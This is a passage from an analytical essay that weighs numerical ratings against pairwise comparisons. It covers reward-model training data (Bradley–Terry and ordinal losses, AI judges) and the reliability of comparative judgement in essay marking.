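If different people score the two answers, differences in their severity can make a comparison more informative than the two ratings. When momentary error has the same variance, σ², in both formats, this happens near a tie once the variance in severity exceeds 0.57σ².

However, the calculation ignores the average of the two scores, which places both answers relative to everything else on the same scale. In a large collection of answers of similar quality, where all raters use the scale in the same way, the average is as useful as the difference between the scores. A comparison then carries only 1/π, or 32%, of the information in two scores, and the break-even ratio doubles to about 3.1. Reward-model data will usually fall between these two cases, because scores are only partly comparable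 across raters and prompts.

### Scoring and choosing in seven tasks

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured the noise in both formats through seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numerical answers or to choose which of two items had the higher number. They then turned the numerical answers into an order by comparing consecutive ones, counting a tie as half an error.

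| Task | Errors, scoring | Errors, choosing | Median time, scoring | Median time, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 18% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% | 525 s | 144 s |
| Ages from photographs | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
| Distances between cities | 46% | 17% | 305 s | 84 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 31% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Advertising taglines | 31% | 29% | 342 s | 251 s |
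| Relevance of search results | 27% | 22% | 185 s | 105 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the table shows how often people disagreed with each other. The times are for a whole task, not a single score or choice.

Choosing produced fewer errors than rating every time, which suggests that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Anyone can turn scores into an order, but scores are guaranteed to hold at least as much information as choices only if people do compare that way.

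But fewer ordering errors do not always mean more information. Thurstone's model can turn the error rates into a ratio of variances if we assume that every pair in a task had the same true gap, though this is crude because real gaps vary. Choosing gives more information when the ratio is above a break-even value, which is higher for easier pairs. For piano notes the ratio is 2.9 and the break-even is 2.0, so choosing gave more information. For circles the ratio is also 2.9, but the pairs were easy enough for choosing to be right 94% of the time, which puts the break-even at 4.0. The scores therefore held more information about the size of the gap, even though they put the circles in the wrong order three times as often. The scores also held more information for ages, where the ratio is 1.4 and the break-even is 2.5. Choosing was about twice as fast for circles and ages, which would be enough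 to reverse both results if the choosing and scoring versions covered the same pairs.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from five people's responses, and repeated this 100 times with different people. For distances between cities, choices gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For piano notes the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions (0.444 against 0.508), and for spelling there was practically none (0.358 against 0.350). They averaged the scores without correcting for differences in people's severity or use of the scale, and such a correction might have made the scores more accurate.

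They also prove that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate, so which format is better does not depend on the size of the data set. The theorem doesn't show where the two formats are equally accurate, because its upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, let each rater distort the scale in any way that preserves the rater's own ranking. They prove that some estimators based on the ratings always beat every estimator based on the ranking alone. Badly calibrated ratings can therefore be worth more than their order, contrary to the popular view. But the proof assumes that the ratings and the ranking express the same judgement. If people order answers differently and less accurately when they rate them, as they did in the seven tasks, the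 result doesn't settle which format to collect.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and pairwise choices lead to the same preferences between a chatbot's answers. Thirteen people rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the same answers in 500 pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the choice on 59% of the pairs. When the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, the figure was 58%.

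The human figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because most of it involves ties. On 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners on only 14%. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. That agreement was 62.7%, and agreement between the ratings and the choices, scored the same way, was 63%. Two panels of three should agree more closely than one person and a panel, so the format probably has some effect, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch. In another test, annotators rated two answers side by side, and the preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the individual ratings on 58% of pairs, even though both formats were ratings.

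Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the chatbot. When people compared these picks with a stronger model's answers, the chatbot's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained model and to 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the win rate rose by 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the choice-trained one. They conclude that a reward model does better when answers are evaluated in the format it was trained on. But each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead for ratings is too small to support this. The larger lead for choices isn't a fair test, because the choices cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150.

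For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited five experts for each of three types of Chinese painting. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing 612 pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. These figures correspond to average correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62.

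The choices had an advantage because rating 50 paintings on a five-point scale forces many ties, and because each expert made 612 choices for every 50 ratings. If every judgement had a fresh error of the same size and the paintings were similar in quality, the choices would hold about eight times as much information as the ratings. If those errors were also the only reason experts disagreed, the correlation between experts would have risen from 0.62 with ratings to 0.93 with choices. It rose only to 0.74, which suggests that most of the remaining disagreement came from lasting differences in taste, which more choices by the same expert cannot average out. However, Zhao and colleagues report that choices still did better in checks with equal numbers of judgements.

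The ratings gave the choices a scale. Paintings whose ratings showed little disagreement served as fixed points, and the choices determined the order of the rest. Two methods of turning the choices into scores from 1 to 5 then differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. Some of that convergence is automatic, because both methods used the same fixed points. Still, combining ratings and choices this way is sensible, and it requires good ratings for only some items.

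### AI judges that score and compare

The largest measured advantage for comparing comes from a task that is naturally comparative. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted replies to personal problems that took the same stance as a human reply, such as comforting or challenging. They had two language models, Gemma and Qwen, judge six candidate replies to each of 300 problems. In one mode, the judge scored the stance of the candidate and the human reply separately. In the other, it scored how the candidate differed from the human reply, on a scale from −2 to 2.

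The two judges' results correlated at 0.36 with separate scores and at 0.71 with direct comparisons. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of calls to a judge, k, whose average would reach a reliability of 0.8 if a single call has reliability r:

k = 4(1 − r)/r

Separate scores took about seven calls per candidate, while comparisons took about 1.6. Comparisons also agreed more with people's majority rankings of replies (73%) than separate scores did (63% to 69%).

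Separate scores did much better when the judges rated the general quality of the advice. They correlated at 0.59 among replies from one model and at 0.78 among replies from different models, for which the formula gives 2.8 and 1.1 calls, respectively. Similarity of stance is a relation between two replies, so scoring them separately allows an error in each score, whereas quality can be judged without a reference reply.

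These call counts are probably too low for both formats, because the formula assumes that errors are independent across calls, while repeated calls to one language model share its biases. Two judges can also agree because they share a bias. The result is therefore a good reason to use comparisons when the question is about how two answers relate, but a weak reason to abandon ratings of quality.

### Ties and degrees of preference

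A plain choice discards information about how much better one answer is than the other. Letting the judge say "slightly better" or "equal" recovers some of it. The next table extends the break-even calculation to comparisons with more options, assuming that the answers are about equally good and that judges place the boundaries between options as well as possible.

| Options | Share of the information in an exact difference | Worth in plain choices |
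|---|---|---|
| 2 (A or B) | 64% | 1.00 |
| 3 (with a tie) | 81% | 1.27 |
| 4 (slightly or clearly better, no tie) | 88% | 1.39 |
| 5 (the same, with a tie) | 92% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.52 |
| Exact difference | 100% | 1.57 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first one or two extra options. Even reporting the exact difference can improve precision only by a constant factor. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of Shah and colleagues' work, shows that the squared error still falls in inverse proportion to the number of judgements. A judge's severity still cancels in these formats, but differences in how judges use the scale become a problem again, because one judge's "slightly better" may be another's "much better".

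Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 models collected four degrees of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. They propose turning each label into a fraction Z, with 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, and so on. The loss for a pair with score gap Δ = r_A − r_B is

Z × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + (1 − Z) × log(1 + e^Δ)

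which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when Z is 0 or 1. A tie pulls the two scores together. "Slightly better" pulls the gap towards 1.10, at which the model gives A a 75% chance of winning.

The method requires the average label for a pair to equal the share of people who would prefer answer A. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, although few labellers can know that. Under Thurstone's model, counting a tie as half a win seems to come close to meeting the requirement. Suppose judges call a tie 31% of the time when two answers are equally good. If A would win 75% of forced choices against C, these judges will choose A 61% of the time, choose C 14% of the time and call a tie 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 73%, close to the 75% from forced choices. Discarding the ties gives A 81%, which exaggerates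 the gap.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit random noise. In their experiments, models trained on finer labels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and including some tied pairs helped. One of the four types of label was the exact probability that A is better, which no person could report. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the loss function works than that people can provide useful finer labels.

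Wang and colleagues tried other ways of using degrees of preference. They set the strength m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the table, Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and a positive push widens this gap. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers.

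| Loss | Formula | Push at Δ = 2, "slightly better" | Push at Δ = 2, "much better" | RewardBench, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 91.5 |
| Margin | log(1 + e^(m−Δ)) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 91.5 |
| Scaled | m × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 92.7 |
| Fractional labels | Liu and colleagues' loss | −0.13 | 0.12 | not tested |

The margin loss requires a wide gap for a strong preference. The scaled loss counts a strong preference as if the same result had occurred three times. That may help training, but it is still one judgement, so standard errors that count it three times would be too small. Of the methods in the table, only fractional labels can narrow a gap that has grown too wide.

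Developers without strength labels may still know how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts choices into groups where times should be comparable, ranks the choices in each group by speed, and trains the reward model to give faster choices wider score gaps. This avoids having to convert seconds into a score gap. Grouping matters because choices also take longer when the reader is slow or the answer is long. The method needed less data to reach a given accuracy, but the experiments used simulated response times or, for language models, agreement between annotators. They therefore leave open whether real labellers' response times are informative enough.

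### Training on ratings, on choices or on both

The best test of ratings against choices for reward models comes from Wang and colleagues, because it used the same prompts, answers and annotators for both. Three to five people per task rated two answers for helpfulness, then chose one, with no option for a tie, and marked how strongly they preferred it. The team removed tasks with strong disagreement or no clear overall preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

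A 70-billion-parameter model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. Training on graded choices with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss gave 92.7%, and training on plain choices with the unscaled loss gave 91.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so ratings and graded choices did about equally well and plain choices did somewhat worse. These results fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

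The two kinds of label were similar but not interchangeable. Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps partly because annotators had just given the ratings when they chose. Yet they still had an overall preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Training the ratings-trained model further with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7%. The gain is small but consistent with the choices adding detail that a five-point scale misses.

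In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which a mixture of ratings and comparisons is clearly better than either alone. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, which puts both formats on one scale. In simulations with 100 items, equal costs and randomly chosen pairs, ratings, comparisons and an even mixture performed almost equally well. The mixture did better when a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, accuracy on the best items mattered most, and the ratings determined which items to compare. In one version with a budget of 100,000 ratings, a weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for mixtures with at least 10% of the budget in each.

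For chatbots whose answers mostly score near the top of the scale, an attractive plan is to use cheap ratings to find the good answers and then compare those carefully. The simulations show that mixing ratings and comparisons can help, but not how much it would help with a realistic number of human ratings. They used a budget equivalent to 1,000 ratings per item, and the simulated raters all shared one neutral point, so none was more severe than another.

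### Pairs made from ratings

Many data sets contain ratings that developers later turn into pairs. If a labeller rates nine answers, the ratings give up to 36 pairs with a winner, but the single error in each answer's rating affects all eight of its pairs. Under Thurstone's model, the order of nine exact ratings is a ranking, so if the answers are similar, the 36 pairs together carry as much information as 10.9 independent comparisons, the same as a ranking collected directly. Rounding the ratings loses some of this information, and the ties it creates leave fewer pairs.

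Using different raters makes the dependence between comparisons worse. Suppose one person rates A and B, and another rates C and D. If the first is more lenient, A will tend to beat C and B will tend to beat D, even though the two pairs share no answers. If severity has the same variance as momentary error, the two results have a correlation of 1/3. Choosing pairs that share no answers therefore doesn't guarantee independence when the pairs come from ratings instead of a single ranking.

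Selecting the top-rated answer also tends to exaggerate the rating gap, because the highest of several ratings is likely to have benefited from a favourable error. Among four equally good answers, the top-rated one will lead the average of the others by luck, on average by 1.37 standard deviations of the rating error. UltraFeedback's method of pairing the top answer with a random lower one avoids this problem as long as it records only the winner. Using the rating gap as a margin in the loss would train the reward model on differences that don't exist.

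Wang and colleagues report that pairs made from ratings produced comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models in early trials, though they give no figures. A developer who already has ratings can avoid the conversion by training the reward model to predict them directly, with a separate severity term for each rater, so that each rating counts once. Ratings by the same person or of answers to the same prompt still need to be grouped when calculating standard errors.

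## How reliable comparative judgement of essays is

Examiners have judged the same essays by marks, rankings and pairwise choices, timed the work and checked the results against the students' marks on other papers. Reward-model research mostly lacks this kind of test. Examiners report a reliability, often close to 0.9, for almost every scale they build by comparative judgement. When two people mark the same essays separately, their marks commonly correlate at only 0.5 or 0.6. This gap is weaker evidence for pairwise choices than it looks, because the two figures describe very different amounts of work.

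### From scripts to a scale

Suppose an exam board wants to put 60 essays on a scale. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, describe the usual procedure. The organiser removes the students' names, scans the essays and writes a short question such as "Which is the better writing?" Several judges then log in to a website that shows them two essays at a time, usually picked at random. They click on the better one in each pair. Judges normally get no mark scheme and little or no training.

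Sixty essays form 1,770 possible pairs, but the judges need to compare only some of them, as long as those pairs link all the essays together. Jones and Davies give a common rule of ten times as many comparisons as essays, or 600 here. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears in 20 on average.

The organiser then fits the Bradley–Terry model. The software starts with a rough strength for each essay, based on its wins and losses, and repeatedly updates it:

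new strength = old strength × (actual wins ÷ expected wins)

The expected wins are calculated from the current strengths of the essay and its opponents. An essay that met mostly strong opponents has few expected wins, so it can get a high strength without winning many comparisons. When the strengths stop changing, their logarithms are the scores. Each comparison gives p(1−p) of information, and the standard error of an essay's score is one over the square root of the total information from its comparisons.

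Organisers often check for judges whose choices conflict with the fitted scores unusually frequently, and may drop them. Jones and Davies rarely find this check informative. The cut-off is arbitrary, and removing one judge can make another look like a misfit.

### Scale separation reliability

The reliability that these studies usually report is the scale separation reliability, or SSR. It estimates how much of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between the essays:

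SSR = (observed variance − mean squared standard error) / observed variance

Suppose five essays have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with standard errors of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The scores have a variance of 2.00, and the squared standard errors average 0.52. The scale separation reliability (SSR) is therefore (2.00 − 0.52)/2.00, or 0.74. Researchers conventionally want an SSR of at least 0.7.

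Doubling the number of comparisons would halve the mean squared error to 0.26. The observed variance includes this error, so it would fall to about 1.74, and the SSR would rise to 0.85. But the SSR also depends on how much the essays differ. If the true differences between the five essays were half as large and the standard errors stayed the same, the SSR would be only 0.41.

### Split-halves reliability

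Split-halves reliability tests agreement between judges more directly. The analyst divides the judges into two groups at random, estimates a set of scores from each group's choices and correlates the two sets. Jones and Davies typically repeat this 100 times and report the median correlation. They prefer it to the SSR because it is easier to understand.

They also warn that the SSR tends to be higher than the split-halves correlation, and that they have occasionally seen an SSR above 0.7 with a correlation below 0.7. This can happen even when the SSR is right, because each half has only half of the comparisons and so gives a noisier scale. If the full scale has a reliability of R, the two halves should correlate at about R/(2 − R), which is 0.67 for an SSR of 0.8 and 0.54 for an SSR of 0.7. For the halves to correlate at 0.7, the full scale needs a reliability of about 0.82.

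Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, compared the SSR with split-half reliability in 26 assessments with an average SSR of 0.80. They concluded that the SSR measures split-half reliability well and can also measure agreement between groups of judges. However, they treated differences of up to 0.3 as small, which is a loose standard when the question is often whether a scale is adequate or poor. The halves also weren't fully independent, because the software considered earlier pairs when choosing new ones.

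### What the two measures miss

The SSR treats every comparison as independent, even when one judge makes many of them. A single judge with firm but unusual tastes could produce a scale with an SSR close to 1, even if another judge might order the essays differently. Comparing the scales from separate groups of judges reveals such disagreement. The SSR can also be too high when the analyst took the pairs from rankings, as explained earlier, or when the software chose pairs adaptively, which the next section covers.

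With few comparisons, the SSR can be too high by chance. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) simulated sets of items that were all equally good, so the true reliability was zero. With 30 items, the SSR overestimated the reliability on average until each item had about 25 comparisons.

Neither measure can detect a bias that all the judges share. If everyone favours long essays, the two halves will still agree. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites an experiment by McMahon and Jones in which students and teachers judged answers about a chemistry experiment. The students prioritised factual recall and the teachers prioritised scientific explanation, yet both scales had high reliability (0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers). High reliability means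 that similar judges would produce a similar scale, but it doesn't show which group's judgement to use.

### How many comparisons each script needs

The three main recommendations for how many comparisons each script needs appear to conflict. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 data sets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per script are generally enough.

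Unlike the other two numbers, 41 is how many comparisons Crompvoets and colleagues recommend for the SSR to be a trustworthy estimate, not for the scale to be reliable. They simulated between 20 and 100 items with different spreads of true quality and counted how many comparisons it took for the SSR to fall no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of cases. They based the recommendation on deliberately cautious conditions, with 20 items and a true variance of only 0.5. A margin of 0.05 would take 72 comparisons and a margin of 0.01 more than 200. They say that a scale with fewer than 41 comparisons may be reliable enough, but that the SSR cannot confirm it.

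Kinnear and colleagues combine their lenient number of comparisons with a stricter reliability threshold. They found that the SSR is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges, but they recommend requiring an SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7. This is close to 0.82, the SSR at which two halves should correlate at 0.7. "Ten comparisons for every script" is ambiguous. If it means ten times as many comparisons as scripts, as in Jones and Davies's rule, each script appears in 20 comparisons. If each script appears in only ten, Verhavert and colleagues' figures imply that many scales would miss the 0.8 threshold.

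The right number also depends on how much the scripts differ. Let V be the variance of true quality on the log-odds scale, and let c be the average error variance per script divided among the comparisons, so that n comparisons per script leave an error variance of c/n. The number needed for a reliability of R is then

n = [R/(1 − R)] × c/V

The next table applies this formula to random pairs, assuming true quality is normally distributed and all the judges share one standard. In the table, n is the total number of comparisons in which a script appears.

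| True variance V | c | Comparisons for 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 23 | 39 | 88 |
| 1.0 | 5.7 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| 1.59 | 6.7 | 10 | 17 | 38 |
| 3.0 | 8.7 | 7 | 12 | 26 |

Crompvoets and colleagues consider a true variance of 1.59 realistic because it fits a set of 135 argumentative texts by secondary-school students. For that variance, the formula gives numbers of comparisons close to those of Verhavert and colleagues. Scripts with a true variance of 0.5 need more than twice as many comparisons because they differ so little in quality, even though evenly matched pairs are more informative. An organiser who applies a rule from a mixed-ability class to a selective one could therefore collect far too few comparisons.

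These numbers don't carry over directly to reward models, which do not estimate each answer's quality separately.

### Ofqual's test of marking, ranking and comparing

The most direct comparison of the three formats comes from Ofqual, England's exam regulator. *Rank ordering versus marking*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, used 60 answers to each of three history questions from AS-level papers, which students usually sit at 17. Teams of six to eight examiners had already marked the answers for another study. New teams of 12 to 15, which included some of the same people, then ranked and compared them. Each examiner ranked all 60 answers from best to worst and also made 60 choices between random pairs. Half the examiners did the ranking first, and half did the pairs first.

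Ranking 60 essays is hard, so the examiners first studied six or seven sample answers ranging from weak to strong. They placed each new answer between two samples and then compared it with its neighbours. For both new tasks, they replaced the mark scheme with a diagram of what makes a good historical argument.

| | Marking | Ranking | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners per question | 6–8 | 12–15 | 12–15 |
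| Average correlation between two examiners | 0.52–0.54 | 0.50–0.57 | – |
| Average correlation with the principal examiner | 0.53–0.62 | 0.57–0.63 | – |
| SSR | – | – | 0.87–0.88 |
| Average correlation with marks on another paper | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Individual examiners agreed with each other about as well when they ranked as when they marked. Ranking might do slightly better in a fairer test, because most of the people who ranked had never marked that paper. Pairwise choices have no entry for agreement between examiners because the model pools everyone's choices into one scale.

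The last row compares the formats on a common measure, the correlation between each pooled scale and the students' marks on the other paper of the same history qualification, as calculated by Holmes and colleagues. No format was consistently better. On one question the correlation was 0.61 for marking and 0.53 for pairs, and on another it was 0.62 for marking and 0.66 for pairs.

Organisers can raise the SSR slightly by choosing which judges to exclude. Holmes and colleagues had two unusual judges, who were equally far from the average in how often their choices conflicted with the scale. They dropped one, which raised the SSR from 0.87 to 0.88, and kept the other because dropping that judge would have lowered it from 0.88 to 0.87. The effect is tiny, but choosing judges by their effect on the SSR makes it a less independent check.

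### Why 0.88 does not beat 0.55

An SSR of 0.88 describes a scale built from the choices of 12 to 15 people. A correlation of about 0.55 describes how well one examiner agrees with another. Averaging many examiners' marks would also produce a far more reliable scale than any one of them could. In its general form, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judgements that correlate at r:

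reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Pooling the marks of seven markers who correlate at 0.53 gives a reliability of 0.89. Pooled marking was therefore about as reliable as pooled comparison and used roughly half as many examiners.

Even this comparison is approximate, because the correlations use rank orders while the SSR uses variances on the log-odds scale. That scale stretches the distances between very good and very bad scripts in a way that marks do not. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, avoid comparing reliabilities for this reason and, like Holmes and colleagues, test how well each scale predicts other results.

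The same arithmetic implies that one mark contributes roughly as much to reliability as four comparisons. The ratio of reliability to unreliability, R/(1 − R), grows in proportion to the number of judgements. An SSR of 0.88 took about 25 comparisons per answer and corresponds to a ratio of 7.3. Each comparison therefore contributes about 0.29 to the ratio, while a single mark contributes 1.13.

Holmes and colleagues got a similar number with a different method. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the comparisons for one question and found that 4.2 comparisons per answer predicted results on the other paper about as well as one examiner's marks. A comparison took five minutes on average, or two and a half minutes per answer, so 4.2 comparisons per answer took ten and a half minutes. Ranking took about 15 minutes per answer, and they assumed marking took about as long, though they did not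 time it.

Holmes and colleagues also report that five comparisons per answer matched the average of two examiners' marks, which would make comparing much cheaper than double marking. This is hard to accept, because matching two marks should take about twice as many comparisons as matching one, not 20% more. The likelier explanation is that the Bradley–Terry model becomes unreliable with so little data. The fits became erratic below about 150 comparisons in total, and the match with single marking came at 130, so a few extra comparisons at that point may mainly make the fit more stable. The researchers themselves say that an exam board would need a safety margin.

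The comparison between full teams is more favourable to pairs. On the same question, 12 examiners' rankings correlated with the other paper at 0.65 and their pairwise choices at 0.66. The rankings would have taken about 175 hours, at the average reported time of 14.6 hours per examiner, while the choices took about 60. Some of the ranking time was probably wasted, because adding examiners to a team this large improves the prediction very little.

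### Many judges or better judgements

Benton and Gallacher argue that comparative judgement works well because it combines many people's judgements in a good statistical model, not because people judge better when they see two essays side by side. They tested this on 150 English essays of about 500 words, written for GCSE exams, which students take at 16. Sixteen judges had compared the essays in random pairs, about 13 times per essay, and a different group of 17 examiners had marked every essay.

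They then used the marks to simulate the comparison study. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they assigned the pair to one of the markers and looked up the marks that person had given. The essay with the higher mark won, and they broke ties at random. The simulation had the same pairs and the same number of judgements as the real study, but its results came from marks instead of direct comparisons.

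The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with the students' marks for supervised English coursework and for a separate English literature qualification. Adjusted marks correct for how severe each marker was and how widely they spread their marks.

| Scores from | Minutes per essay | Coursework | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One adjusted mark | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
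| Average of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons built from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The imitation comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real comparisons did. With about 125 students, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the experiment couldn't detect a small advantage for either kind. But it gave no sign that comparing made the examiners' judgements more accurate. Adjusting the marks for differences between markers closed almost half of the gap between one mark and the real comparisons.

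This seems to conflict with the seven crowdsourcing tasks described earlier, in which people made fewer ordering errors when they chose between items than when they gave numbers. Both results may be right, because an experienced examiner with a mark scheme has a practised scale to use and someone guessing the area of a circle doesn't.

The imitation comparisons took 94 minutes of marking per essay, four times as long as the real comparisons, which complicates the conclusion. So a quick choice between two essays was as good as ordering them by two careful marks. The marks also lost much of their value when they were turned into wins and losses. The average of 17 marks predicted the literature results at 0.74, while the comparisons built from those marks predicted them at 0.65.

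In this study, double marking predicted about as well as comparative judgement but took less time, 14 minutes per essay instead of 23.5. Judges took three and a half minutes to read about 1,000 words and choose between the essays. That is close to normal reading speed, so they could not have gone much faster without skimming.

Benton and Gallacher found no sign that comparing essays made judges more likely to reward length, a common worry about quick holistic choices. Very short essays scored poorly under every method, and very long ones scored no better than those of average length.

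### Pairs, packs of ten and quick marks

If the benefit of comparative judgement comes from having many judges, a faster way of marking might provide it with less work. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested this with 450 GCSE English essays, 150 for each of three methods. Examiners compared pairs, ranked packs of ten, or gave quick marks by placing each essay in one of a few broad levels for content and for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within the level. Walland and Benton then checked the resulting scores against the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam paper.

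| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 150 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 22 | – | 0.60–0.64 |
| Quick marks | 3 | 23 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Rankings of ten | 3 | 23 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Rankings of ten | 7.5 | 57 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Pairs | 6 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pairs | 10 | 46 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs | 18.7 | 85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

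Three quick marks took about as long as one ordinary mark and predicted results on the other essay significantly better. Comparing pairs took twice as long to reach the same correlation of 0.71. This fits Benton and Gallacher's argument, since quick marks combine several people's views without anyone comparing essays.

Ranking was a quick way to reach a high reliability. An examiner took 31 minutes to rank ten essays and 3.65 minutes to compare two. If the essays in a pack were equally good, a ranking would carry as much information as 14.1 comparisons under the Plackett–Luce model, which works out to 2.2 minutes per comparison. Three rankings would then provide as much information about each essay as about 8.5 comparisons. Their reliability of 0.80 is somewhat higher than that suggests, since ten comparisons per essay gave only 0.75. One reason may be that the essays differed in quality,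 which brings the information in a ranking closer to that from comparing every pair separately.

But the rankings did not predict better, despite their higher reliability. With 7.5 rankings per essay, the correlation with the other essay was 0.64, lower than the 0.66 from six comparisons. The set of essays used for rankings was harder to predict even from ordinary marks (0.60, against 0.64 for the set used for pairs), which explains part of the gap. Judges' tastes may explain another part, because they affect all ten positions in a ranking and the reliability formula does not account for them. The difference could also be due to chance, because no difference in prediction between the three new methods was statistically significant.

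Walland and Benton warn that the reliabilities of the quick marks and the comparisons are not on the same scale, so the last column is the better guide. Their times also leave out training and monitoring markers, which might take less time with comparative judgement.

### The case for comparing, and its critics

Besides saving time per essay, comparative judgement works without a mark scheme, and Jones and Davies recommend it when nobody can write a satisfactory one. A researcher who wants to measure how well students understand a mathematical concept may recognise good understanding but struggle to list everything that could demonstrate it. Developing a conventional test can take years, while a comparison study can take days. Judges can even compare answers to different questions, as long as all the answers show the quality the study measures. Teachers may also teach to a mark scheme, and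 examiners following one may have to give a good but unexpected answer a poor mark.

Kelly and colleagues find poor support for the claim, often made by advocates of comparative judgement, that people are naturally better at comparing things than at judging one thing alone. Advocates usually cite Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, but Thurstone worked with things that people can take in almost at a glance, such as handwriting samples. A judge who compares two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up measuring both against an internal standard, which comparison is meant to avoid.

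Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal". Much of his book describes how easily irrelevant suggestions sway people, and he used his research to argue for exam questions with objectively correct answers. Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of comparative judgement, has said that Thurstone's psychology is unnecessary because the method works in so many settings. Kelly and colleagues also point out that, if he is right, the psychology can't be a reason to trust the method. Benton and Gallacher's results make the psychological claim look weaker still, at least for trained examiners.

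Kelly and colleagues' other main criticism is of the idea that comparative judgement is inherently valid because it distils what experts think. Researchers rarely say who counts as an expert. Some recruit experienced examiners, while in one study untrained pupils aged 12 to 15 produced a scale that correlated well with the experts'. Advocates also praise the method for combining diverse views, yet many studies remove judges whose views differ too much. A statistic cannot show whether such a judge is careless or has noticed something the others missed.

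The lack of reasons matters most when someone challenges a result. An examiner can point to the parts of a mark scheme that an essay met, but a list of wins and losses does not show why it won or lost. Pollitt suggests sending disputed scripts for more comparisons. Kelly and colleagues reply that more comparisons do not show that the judges are using appropriate criteria, though they do not think the method is fundamentally flawed. A researcher who needs a scale for an experiment may reasonably accept the lack of reasons, but a student who has lost a university place has a stronger claim to an explanation.

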